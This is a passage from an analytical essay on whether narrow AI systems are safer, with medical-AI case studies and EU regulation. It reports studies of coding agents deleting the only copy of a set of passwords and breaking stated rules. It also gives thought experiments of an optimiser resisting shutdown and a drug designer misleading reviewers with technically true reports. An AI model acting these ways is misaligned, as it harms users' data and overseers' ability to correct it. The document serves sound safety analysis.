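| Labels documents "useful" or "less useful" | No | The label is a judgement about the evidence |
| Supplies its results to another program that recommends a decision | No, if together they materially influence the decision | The law treats the combination as a single system |
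| Predicts from the documents whether the applicant will overstay | No | This is profiling |

If the supplier added one folder called "probably irrelevant", the program might use the same model and file documents just as accurately as before, but officers would read some documents last, or not at all, because of the program's judgement. The new folder would probably end the exemption. The European Commission's *AI Act* page similarly lists software that sorts CVs for recruitment as high-risk. By contrast, the draft guidelines' examples of a narrow procedural task include filing school applications by the grade each child is applying for.

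The supplier cannot keep the exemption just by requiring a person to approve the results. It also cannot rely on terms of service that rule out high-risk uses if its advertising promotes them. If the visa office makes the program high-risk by changing its purpose, the office may take on the provider's legal duties. These rules deal sensibly with deliberate changes of purpose.

They deal less well with ordinary mistakes. Suppose the exempt version files 99% of documents correctly and each application contains 20 documents. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that an application has at least one misfiled document is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. An officer may miss a marriage certificate because the program filed it under "translations" instead of "supporting evidence". If this changed the decision in only one in fifty of the affected applications, it would change about 360 decisions in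 every 100,000, and some people would lose a visa because of a program that never assesses applicants.

Relins and Birks make the same objection to rules that reserve close scrutiny for "high-stakes" uses. A summary of an incident looks like routine paperwork, but a supervisor may rely on it to decide whether a child needs protection. They argue that the stakes depend on where an output goes within an organisation, and that many minor uses together may change what a police force knows and decides in ways that are very difficult to audit. They are writing about general-purpose AI, but the visa program has the same problem even though it is narrow.

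### Who does the testing

Relins and Birks concede that narrow AI has a poor record in criminal justice, citing research on facial recognition, the prediction of reoffending and predictive policing. This record is consistent with their wider argument, since researchers could demonstrate the failures partly because each program had a definite task and an output they could check. But police forces and courts were already using many of the programs by then. The fixed task made testing possible but didn't ensure that anyone tested the programs before they harmed people.

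Regulation could close that gap by making providers test their systems first, as the requirements for high-risk systems are meant to do. But Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that providers can follow to show compliance, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. By then they had published only one, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Medical regulators have required evidence for much longer, although that requirement alone doesn't show how well makers validate their devices.

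The visa program would not be hard to check. Staff could take a few hundred decided applications, file the documents by hand, and ask officers whether any document they had missed would have changed the decision. This sample would be too small to measure an effect as rare as 360 in 100,000, but it would show how often documents were misfiled and whether officers noticed. The exemption does not require the provider or the visa office to do this check.

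## The case that a bounded task gives false reassurance

The European exemption for narrow procedural tasks rests on the idea that such tasks are too small to matter much. Sceptics think people reason this way about bounded tasks in general. When people are told that a system does one limited job, they say, people assume that it will keep to the job, that it can't do much damage there, and that nobody needs to watch it closely.

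### A modest task and an immodest plan

In a 2017 talk at Google, Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a scene from the film *Fantasia* to illustrate the doubt that an AI system will keep to a bounded task. In the scene, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom keeps fetching water until it floods the room. Soares asked the audience to imagine that the broom runs a program that gives a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The program predicts the score for each available action and picks one with a high expected score.

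This task looks bounded because the score can't exceed 1 and the broom gains nothing by filling a second cauldron. But the expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full, which never quite reaches 1. Even at 99.9%, there might be a slow leak, or the water might be slightly below the brim. Another bucket raises the probability a little, and the program has no penalty for a wet floor.

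An obvious repair is to penalise the broom for effort. Suppose, with invented figures, that the remaining chance of failure is 0.1%, and that each extra bucket halves it but carries a penalty of 0.0001 points. The first three extra buckets gain 0.0005, 0.00025 and 0.000125 points, so the broom fetches them. The fourth would gain only 0.0000625, so it stops. The repair works as long as buckets are the only way to fetch water. If there is also a hose, and Mickey forgot to penalise its use, the broom causes a flood again. Soares argues more generally that people care about many things they forget to put in the score, and that a strong optimiser will often push those things to extremes.

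Switching the broom off is also difficult. If the program can predict that a stopped broom is less likely to fill the cauldron, actions that prevent a stop get a higher score. One proposed fix makes the expected score the same whether or not someone presses a stop button. The broom then has no reason to interfere with the button, but it also has no reason to preserve it. Soares pointed out that such a system would accept a software update that deleted the button as unused code. At the time, Soares knew of no method that avoided both problems.

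Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Limited AGI*, considers whether developers could avoid all this by limiting a system's powers. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with something like the full range of human abilities.) The hope is that limited tasks need only limited powers, so developers would never have to run a dangerous search for plans and then make sure it returned a safe one. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Soares led, sees two obstacles:

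- The tendency to acquire more resources and intelligence could arise in many parts of a system, and developers would need to prevent it in each of them. Soares gives the example of a component that manages memory, which might be an open-ended optimiser even if the system's overall goal is modest.
- A general learner has no separate module for thinking about cars and another for thinking about planes. Developers can't simply weaken one and leave the other alone.

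The best reply is that most narrow systems are less like the broom than like Transpara, the mammography program. The broom has a model of its surroundings, a wide choice of actions and a procedure for comparing their long-term results. Transpara has none of these, and a second computer would not give it a higher reward. Yudkowsky's obstacles concern a general system that someone is trying to limit, so they don't apply to a system that never had general abilities. The argument is also uncertain for real agents. It depends on power being useful for nearly any goal, and *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a review of the philosophical arguments, suggests that this may hold only weakly, or not for the goals that advanced AI is likely to have.

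This reply seems right about Transpara. It is less reassuring about agents built on general-purpose models, which plan actions across a whole computer even when their task is small. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four such agents harmless jobs and recorded what else they did. When asked to tidy a folder that held two junk files, some project files and the only copy of a set of passwords, three of the four agents deleted the passwords.

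The full test had 500 tasks and about 7,500 runs. Three of the products, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, act fairly freely by default, and they overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. The fourth, OpenHands, is more inclined to ask before continuing, and it overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands.

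Written limits also helped, though less dependably. In a smaller set of 76 tasks, removing a passage stating what the user had consented to raised Claude Code's violation rate by 12 to 17 percentage points. For one model, the effect shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6 on a broader set of tasks that varied in other ways. All these rates are probably somewhat too high, because a person who rechecked 50 runs agreed with only about three-quarters of the violations the automatic judge had flagged. Stronger models were also available by the end of 2026.

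These agents misjudged what their users wanted, which is a much more ordinary failure than the broom's, and none of them was seeking power. But giving them a small task did not reliably limit what they did, and the software around the model made more difference than the choice of model. Agents can also break a clearly stated limit to finish a task. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models security tasks that they could complete only by breaking the stated rules, and the models broke them in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs.

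### The pull towards agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that even if developers build a system that only advises, it won't stay that way for long, because systems that act are more profitable and more intelligent.

Branwen argues that owners can profit by removing human checks because the process then runs faster. If a person's check takes five seconds and the program's calculation takes another five, removing the person doubles the speed. If a better program needs only a tenth of a second, removing the person makes the process 51 times as fast. So the better the program becomes, the more the owner loses by keeping the person. Branwen's examples include high-frequency trading, where firms would be too slow if people had to approve each trade.

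People may also stop being useful for checking an AI's work. In "advanced chess", human players work with chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that programs suggested. By around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Customers also usually want a result more than advice. For example, someone who asks for directions would often rather already be at the destination.

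Branwen also argues that a system learns better when it is free to choose. Suppose a program must find the point on a line where "safe" values end and "unsafe" ones begin, to within a thousandth of the line's length. If it receives labelled examples at random, it needs on the order of 1,000. If it can choose which point to ask about next, it needs only about 10, because it can halve the remaining interval each time and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Similarly, DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, first learned to predict the moves in human games, but it became superhuman only after playing against itself and seeing the results of its own moves.

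There is a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools, because an agent can always decline to act and so do whatever a tool does. Branwen notes that this assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. The post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* makes the related claim that AI systems must robustly pursue *some* targets to perform well. Those targets may not be the intended ones, as with the game-playing agent that ignored the coin.

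Branwen even disputes Karnofsky's model example of a tool, Google Maps. Drivers act on its routes, their journeys change the traffic, and the new traffic data go back to Google, which presumably tests changes to the product to increase its use. The program that ranks routes may be a tool, but Branwen thinks the program, company and drivers together behave more like an agent.

One weakness of this case is that it uses "agency" for very different freedoms. A mammography program that chose which training images its developers should label next would learn faster, but it still couldn't order a biopsy. Most of Branwen's technical examples are of this kind. They show that choosing data and computations improves performance, but not that a system needs to act in the world, so only the argument about profit bears on safety.

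Sceptics of Branwen's conclusion can answer the argument about profit by pointing to law, liability and cost. To sell Transpara as a replacement for the physician, ScreenPoint would have to go back to the FDA. A hospital that let the program send all-clear letters by itself would have nobody else to blame for a missed cancer. Branwen concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, but adds that the pressure to adopt them will always be there.

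Keeping a person involved may also reduce performance less than Branwen's argument suggests. In the tests by Qu and colleagues, OpenHands completed 74.8% of its tasks, slightly more than the three freer products, which completed between 69.9% and 73.5%. The comparison favors OpenHands, because its figures leave out runs that ran out of time, and the completion rate doesn't count the time a user would spend answering questions. Still, it is hard to see a large penalty for caution in these numbers.

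*LLMs as a planning overhang* considers a policy of restricting agents while promoting language models as tools, and argues that it probably wouldn't hold, because researchers enjoy building things and will build agents anyway. This has already happened in programming, where commercial agents run commands on their users' machines. A programmer can usually restore a deleted file, and nobody needs a licence to try a new coding tool. The restriction is more likely to hold in medicine, where a regulator reviews products before they are used and mistakes are harder to undo.

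### One dangerous ability

A system can keep to its job, remain a tool and still be dangerous if the job is dangerous. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, offered a thought experiment that draws partly on the philosopher Toby Ord. A program is superhuman at designing medicines and knows nothing outside biology and epidemiology. Its goal is to reduce the number of people who die in the fiftieth year from now, and its drugs must pass trials that last a few years. Deaths in that year will be lowest if hardly anyone is still alive by then. The program therefore designs a drug that helps patients throughout the trials but causes sterility or death long afterwards.

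Some readers objected that a person would ask the program to explain its plan, and that a program with no understanding of minds couldn't lie. Armstrong answered that it wouldn't need to lie, because it could print the design with a list of expected improvements, including "reduced mortality", and nobody would realise what the phrase meant. A better objection is that the program isn't very narrow. It has to predict the world's population decades ahead, which designing a drug doesn't require. If its goal covered only the patient, in the way Drexler proposes for AI services, most of the danger would disappear. Armstrong's example is therefore a warning about limiting a system's knowledge but not its goal.

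Misuse doesn't require any such mistake. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* grants that loss of control depends on AGI, but argues that a malicious expert needs only a model that is very good at something harmful. On this view, the first large-scale harms could come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. However, the article doesn't distinguish narrow abilities from narrow systems. One of its examples of harm is flattery by GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. The cases relevant to the safety of bounded tasks are specialised scientific models.

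In the best-known case, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in 2022 that a company's model for designing medicines could be turned to designing poisons. Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022), in *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, a podcast with two of the report's authors, describe how the model produced thousands of designs within hours, some of them at least as toxic as a known nerve agent. That toxicity was only predicted, and *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, notes that nobody made or tested the molecules. The researchers did show how easily someone could redirect a narrow model from a good purpose to a bad one.

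How much this matters in practice is disputed. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) agreed that the redirection was easy and said that people in the field had long known it. But a predicted molecule may be impractical to manufacture, and von Csefalvay saw little reason for anyone to want new chemical weapons when the old ones are lethal enough. The security scholar Margaret Kosal similarly argues in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* (2024) that turning a computer's design into a real substance, and handling it safely, still takes considerable expertise and materials. These are good reasons to think that the 2022 result didn't give anyone a weapon, but they are less reassuring about the future because they depend on manufacture and handling staying difficult.

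Attention has since shifted towards models trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences and protein structures. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,100 of these models, in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguard against misuse. Most biological models pose no substantial risk and have little need for safeguards, so the worry is about the small fraction that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

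The usual reply to the misuse argument is that the risk of misuse is a reason to control who uses a model, whether the model is broad or narrow. Under managed access, a developer keeps the model on its own computers, admits only users with a legitimate purpose and monitors what they do. Developers can also leave sensitive data out of the training set. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* considers a remedy of this kind for chemistry.

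Access limits work only while the developer controls access. Many biological models come with open weights, so anyone can download the trained model. Hanke and colleagues note that such a release cannot be undone, and that users can sometimes restore a missing ability by training the model further on the omitted data. Von Csefalvay adds that controls would not stop a state or a well-funded group that could build its own tools. Managed access therefore mainly hinders people who depend on someone else's model.

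Narrowness does help with deciding which models need such controls, because a known purpose gives a reviewer something definite to assess. Hanke and colleagues propose reviewing the riskiest biological models before anyone trains them. They think this is feasible because developers usually build these models for a specific purpose and know from the start what ability they want. In a general-purpose model, by contrast, a dangerous biological ability may emerge without anyone intending it. The proposed reviews also have weaknesses. They would be voluntary at first, and academic researchers would have to flag their own projects, which might cost them funding.

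### Does the label make people careless?

Finally, sceptics say that calling a system narrow, or "just a tool", makes everyone around it less careful. Branwen expects users to check a tool's answers less as they use and trust it more. Transformer argues that the fixation on AGI leads the public to ignore dangers from narrower abilities. The European exemption suggests that regulators may relax too.

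If this is true, it could cancel the benefit of a bound. Let *e* be a system's error rate and *m* the share of its errors that people miss. The rate of errors that get through is *e* × *m*, so halving the error rate doesn't help if it also doubles the share that people miss. Suppose a narrow system is wrong 2% of the time and its trusting users miss 60% of the errors, so that 1.2% of its outputs are wrong and go uncorrected. If a general-purpose model is wrong 4% of the time but its wary users miss only 25% of the errors, the figure is 1%. The narrow system is slightly less safe because more of its outputs are wrong and uncorrected, even though it makes half as many errors.

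Those figures are invented, and whether real users behave this way would have to be tested. A fair test would give two groups the same system with the same errors, tell one group that it is a specialised tool and the other that it is a general assistant, and compare how many errors each group catches. The errors need to be the same because people check a machine less when it is seldom wrong, whatever it is called, and this could easily be mistaken for an effect of the label. Experiments on automation bias can measure *m*, but most of the claim about regulators and managers would need other evidence, such as whether organisations audit their "narrow" systems less often.

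A bounded task might even make users more careful. A user who has read Transpara's label knows what the program is for and can notice when a colleague uses it for something else. A general assistant comes with no list of intended uses, and its fluent prose may lull users more than a score from 1 to 10 does.

The optimists about control, the defenders of testing and the sceptics therefore disagree largely about questions that evidence can help to answer.

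| Question | Narrow systems lack the means to escape | Narrow systems can be tested | The bound gives false reassurance | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a limited task keep behaviour limited? | Yes, if abilities, aims or permissions are limited too | Test the system and see | Not reliably | How often agents overstep on small tasks, with and without restricted permissions |
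| Will a tool remain a tool? | Yes, given the right incentives or legal limits | Only if a new use requires new evidence | No, because agents pay better | How products' permissions change after launch, in regulated and unregulated fields |
| Can developers remove dangerous abilities and keep useful ones? | In many fields | Largely a separate matter | Seldom, if the system began as a general one | Attempts to remove abilities from capable models, and to restore them afterwards |
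| Do good test results carry over to ordinary use? | Largely a separate matter | Yes, while the inputs resemble the test cases | Less often than buyers assume | The record of medical and industrial systems, especially when inputs change |
| Will people catch the errors that remain? | They can at least switch the system off | More easily when the output is small and definite | Less often, because the label reassures them | Experiments with planted errors, and accident investigations |
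| Can narrow scientific models be kept from misuse? | A dangerous speciality needs strict rules | A known purpose makes early review possible | Not once the weights are public | How many risky models have safeguards, and how well these resist tampering |

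## What the record of medical AI shows

Medicine is a good place to test whether a bounded task makes an AI system safe, because hospitals have used narrow AI for decades and regulators keep records of what goes wrong. The FDA authorised its first two AI devices, which screened for cervical cancer, in 1995. By early 2026 its list included at least 1,357 devices, according to a Reuters investigation that Tuoi Tre News carried as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Almost all the recorded problems are errors, so they provide little evidence about misuse or loss of control.

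### Counting recalls

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI devices on the FDA's list against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%. The researchers counted 182 recall events, but each pairing of a recall with a device was a separate event, so a single fault could count several times if it affected several products.

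Of those events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the share for 510(k) devices in general. Timing may explain part of this. A device cleared in 2023 had not reached its third year when the researchers stopped counting, so a list full of new devices will show mostly early recalls. In the same data, however, 96.6% of devices went their first year without a recall, and 91.8% went five years without one.

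Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If makers recalled 4% of validated devices, this ratio would mean that they recalled about 10% of otherwise similar devices without validation. The odds ratio for devices from publicly traded companies was 5.9. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch early, but did not test this.

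Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, got a weaker result from a similar list. By August 2024, makers had recalled 43 of 903 devices. The raw numbers resemble the earlier finding. Makers recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those whose public documents did not make clear whether there was one. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences between devices, the recall rate in this last group was about 1.4 times the rate for devices with a study (hazard ratio 1.39, 95% credible interval 0.84 to 3.52). The data are therefore compatible with no effect and also with a tripling of the risk. Ren and colleagues still list missing evidence as a risk factor, because their rule required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

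The two analyses differ partly in what they adjust for. Ren and colleagues considered more than 30 factors, including whether a device contains hardware and whether anyone had reported problems with it. Adjusting for hardware seems right, since makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and only 2.1% of standalone programs. Adjusting for reported problems is more doubtful, because if poor testing leads to problems that lead to recalls, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. Devices with weak evidence probably are recalled more often, but nobody knows how much more often, and the reason may simply be that careful companies both test more and make fewer mistakes.

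Neither study can show that narrowness protects patients. Both covered only devices authorised for a stated medical purpose, so neither could compare them with general-purpose systems. A recall may also have nothing to do with AI. Makers attributed 109 of Lee and colleagues' 182 events to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost functions, but another 27 concerned physical or biochemical hazards, which an algorithm is unlikely to cause. The count leaves out faults that a company fixed with an ordinary software update and faults that nobody noticed. A prediction program can be wrong for years before anyone notices, if anyone does.

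### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that uses a patient's record to calculate a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was narrow by any of the definitions used so far, because it could only produce that score.

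*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a widely used proprietary model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics, the group an alert could help most.

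The usual measure of such a model's accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. Other hospitals had similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined results covering 922,754 patients and found an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites.

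Epic disputed the Michigan findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. They had therefore built a model of when clinicians recognise sepsis. A hospital wants to know about the cases that clinicians have *not* recognised, so the Michigan team discarded scores from after a clinician had stepped in, which removed much of the model's apparent accuracy.

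This complicates the argument that a narrow task makes testing possible. Epic tested its model on a clearly defined task, but the test scored the model on the wrong thing. However, outsiders were able to find the fault and measure it using hospital records and a better definition of sepsis.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. This time the results were broadly in line with what Epic had reported, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new version performed better than the first at every site.

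The new version still produces many false alarms. When the researchers set the alert threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital cannot safely copy another hospital's setting. The scores are also unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began before the scores became reliable, and the researchers had to exclude them. The measured accuracy may also be slightly too high, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to define a case. The study was not designed to test whether the alerts save lives.

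The sepsis model shows that a system can stay in use even when people are able to turn it off. Any hospital could have turned off the first version, and the model had no way to prevent that. Yet in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and three years after the release of a better version, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

### Predicting cost instead of need

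The sepsis model at least drew complaints about false alarms. The algorithm that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* performed its assigned task well, but the task itself was poorly chosen.

American health systems run programmes for patients with complicated illnesses, with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose who gets a place. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

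The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. It did not use race, and its predictions were about equally good for black and white patients. Among the 5% with the highest scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so the software would have passed a test of how well it predicted costs.

At the same score, however, black patients were considerably sicker. Those at the threshold for automatic enrolment had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. This was because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several likely causes of this gap, including poverty, difficulty in reaching care, and discrimination or mistrust between patients and doctors. Because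 of the gap, any algorithm that predicted cost accurately would unfairly underestimate black patients' need for care.

A score is *calibrated* across two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups. This score was calibrated across black and white patients for cost but badly miscalibrated for illness. If the hospital had replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it until the gap in illness closed, the share of black patients among those automatically selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

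To see how much the choice of target mattered, the researchers trained new algorithms on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group were black. Changing the target to the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year nearly doubled that share, to 26.7%. The second algorithm was only somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Doctors had the final say on many places but corrected only a small part of the imbalance.

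Under the earlier formula for errors, every patient was inside the scope, and the measured error rate there was low. Restricting inputs or permissions would not have helped, because the software received only ordinary inputs and did nothing but give a score. This kind of failure seems to be the hardest for a defender of narrow systems to answer. To create a narrow task, somebody has to replace a broad aim, such as helping the sickest patients, with a quantity that a computer can predict, and a narrower quantity may leave out more of that aim.

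The defender can reply that the fixed target also made the fault possible to prove and easy to repair. But the researchers also needed unusually good access to the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later health. Most commercial algorithms are closed to outsiders, so similar faults elsewhere may not have been found.

### An AI feature in sinus surgery

The TruDi Navigation System helps surgeons keep track of their instruments inside a patient's head during sinus operations. This case concerns a few severe injuries, rather than errors spread thinly over many patients as in the previous two cases, and the evidence is much weaker.

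Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to TruDi, which had been on sale for about three years. The Reuters investigation found that the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the announcement, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had misled surgeons about where their instruments were. In one, the surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both are suing in Texas.

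Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits and says it only distributed the product. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims, including one that Acclarent accepted a target of 80% accuracy for some of the new technology.

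The reports rose from fewer than 3 a year to about 25, but the published account does not give the number of operations, so we cannot tell whether the rate of reports per operation rose. If surgeons had used TruDi about nine times as often after 2021, that rate would not have changed. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and it warns that the reports cannot establish a cause on their own. Acclarent described the AI feature as recognising parts of the anatomy and calculating the shortest valid path between two points, whereas most of the alleged errors concerned the position of the instruments. The AI might have caused such errors, but so might another part of the system.

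The TruDi case shows how severe a narrow system's errors could be, though it is not good evidence that AI injured anyone. TruDi cannot move a scalpel and only displays information for a qualified surgeon to act on. It has so little autonomy that it would look safe on any scale that measures the risk of losing control. But a wrong position on the screen could still lead to a stroke, because the surgeon is working millimetres from an artery and may have no better source of information.

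Reports about AI devices in general have the same weakness. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports to the FDA between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the agency's list of AI devices. Only about 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Sixteen reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said that it had reviewed all sixteen, that its device had missed one abnormal rhythm, and that no patient had been harmed.

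### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that a narrow system can help patients comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to that standard procedure or to AI-supported screening. The trial used an older version of the program Transpara than the one the FDA cleared in 2024. The program helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each exam and marked suspicious areas for them.

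The researchers then waited to see which cancers the screening had missed. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some grow quickly and were not visible at the screening, but others could have been detected, so the rate of interval cancers is a reasonable test of whether a screening programme works.

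| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The improvement in the top row is statistically significant, but the 12% fall in interval cancers is not, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial only to test whether they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they narrowly did.

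Earlier results from the same trial help explain why "no worse" can count as a success. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports 44% fewer readings and 29% more cancers found, with no increase in false positives. (Its headline reverses the interval-cancer result.) Radiologists are scarce, so a procedure that only matched the old one would be worth having if it needed little more than half as many readings.

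Applying the published rates to the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without, and about 82 and 93 interval cancers. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer afterwards. Chance aside, two large groups chosen at random should develop cancer at about the same rate, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light within the next two years. Early detection may have saved some of those women from worse disease later, but others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have troubled them. The share of cancers found at screening rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the ducts or lobules where they began, which is somewhat reassuring because overtreatment is usually a concern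 with the confined cancers. Longer follow-up would give a clearer picture of how many women benefited and how many were treated unnecessarily.

Transpara is no narrower than the sepsis model or the cost algorithm, so narrowness alone can't explain why it did better. One difference is that its task is more stable. Mammograms are much the same kind of picture from year to year, and the question about them stays the same. Sepsis is harder to define, and doctors change the data by treating the patient while the model is still making predictions. Mammography also has more reliable training labels. ScreenPoint could train its program on biopsy results, while Epic relied on billing codes and the developers of the cost algorithm on spending.

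The Swedish researchers also designed a way of working with the program and compared the whole arrangement with ordinary practice. The program's score affected how many radiologists read an exam, but at least one always did. The researchers chose an outcome that matters to patients and that the program could not influence. This arrangement went beyond the use on Transpara's American label, which covers a physician consulting the program while reading an exam. Good accuracy on stored images would not have shown that a second radiologist could safely be left out.

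The bounded task made the Swedish screening trial much easier to run, because the trial changed one decision and counted one main outcome. That supports the middle view, that narrowness is useful mainly because it helps people collect evidence. But collecting that evidence took years, and few makers of medical AI do such work. Most medical AI devices reach the American market without any requirement to test them on patients. The Swedish result also comes from one screening programme in one country, and it doesn't show that a general-purpose model would have done worse, because the trial didn't include one.

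### Watching devices after sale

The alternative to requiring trials before a device is sold is to monitor it closely afterwards. Lee and colleagues suggest combining the two by having the FDA issue time-limited clearances that would lapse unless the maker supplied confirming evidence. That would suit software whose faults appear early, but the first patients would bear the risk.

Monitoring currently relies heavily on people submitting reports. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database of reported problems and the safety notices that manufacturers issue in 18 European countries. Appearing in both sources was a bad sign, since manufacturers had recalled 8 of the 16 devices that did. They propose a unified system that would combine these sources. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching entry in either source, so a system built only on such reports would have given no warning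 of about half the recalls.

Another idea is to decide at the time of clearance which devices need most attention. *PROACTIVE-AI* describes an online dashboard that estimates a device's risk of recall from information available at clearance. The number of patients in the device's clinical trials influences the dashboard's predictions most. Its developers note that this agrees with Lee and colleagues, but both analyses used the same data, so the agreement adds little independent support.

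A more direct method is to measure how well devices perform in the hospitals that use them. On 18 November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, the head of the patient-safety organisation ECRI, said that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to do this. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI is looking for American hospitals to take part and has begun to accept reports about AI through its existing network for medical device problems. For now this is a plan to design a method, and Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals.

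The FDA may have trouble acting on what such a system finds. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the agency's main unit for assessing AI were laid off or chose to leave in early 2025. They also said that some reviewers' workloads have nearly doubled since. The health department replied that the FDA holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting.

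Schabacker also advised hospitals to decide for themselves, before buying a device, how they will notice that it is failing, who may override it, who may suspend it across a department, and who judges whether it is fit to use again. To notice that the sepsis model was failing, a hospital would have had to compare a few months of alerts with the patients who turned out to have sepsis, using a definition of sepsis that did not depend on when its own doctors had acted.

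## What happens when inputs differ from the training data

An AI system's inputs can differ from its training data even when its task stays the same. A hospital can use a program for exactly the purpose stated on its label and still encounter this distribution shift.

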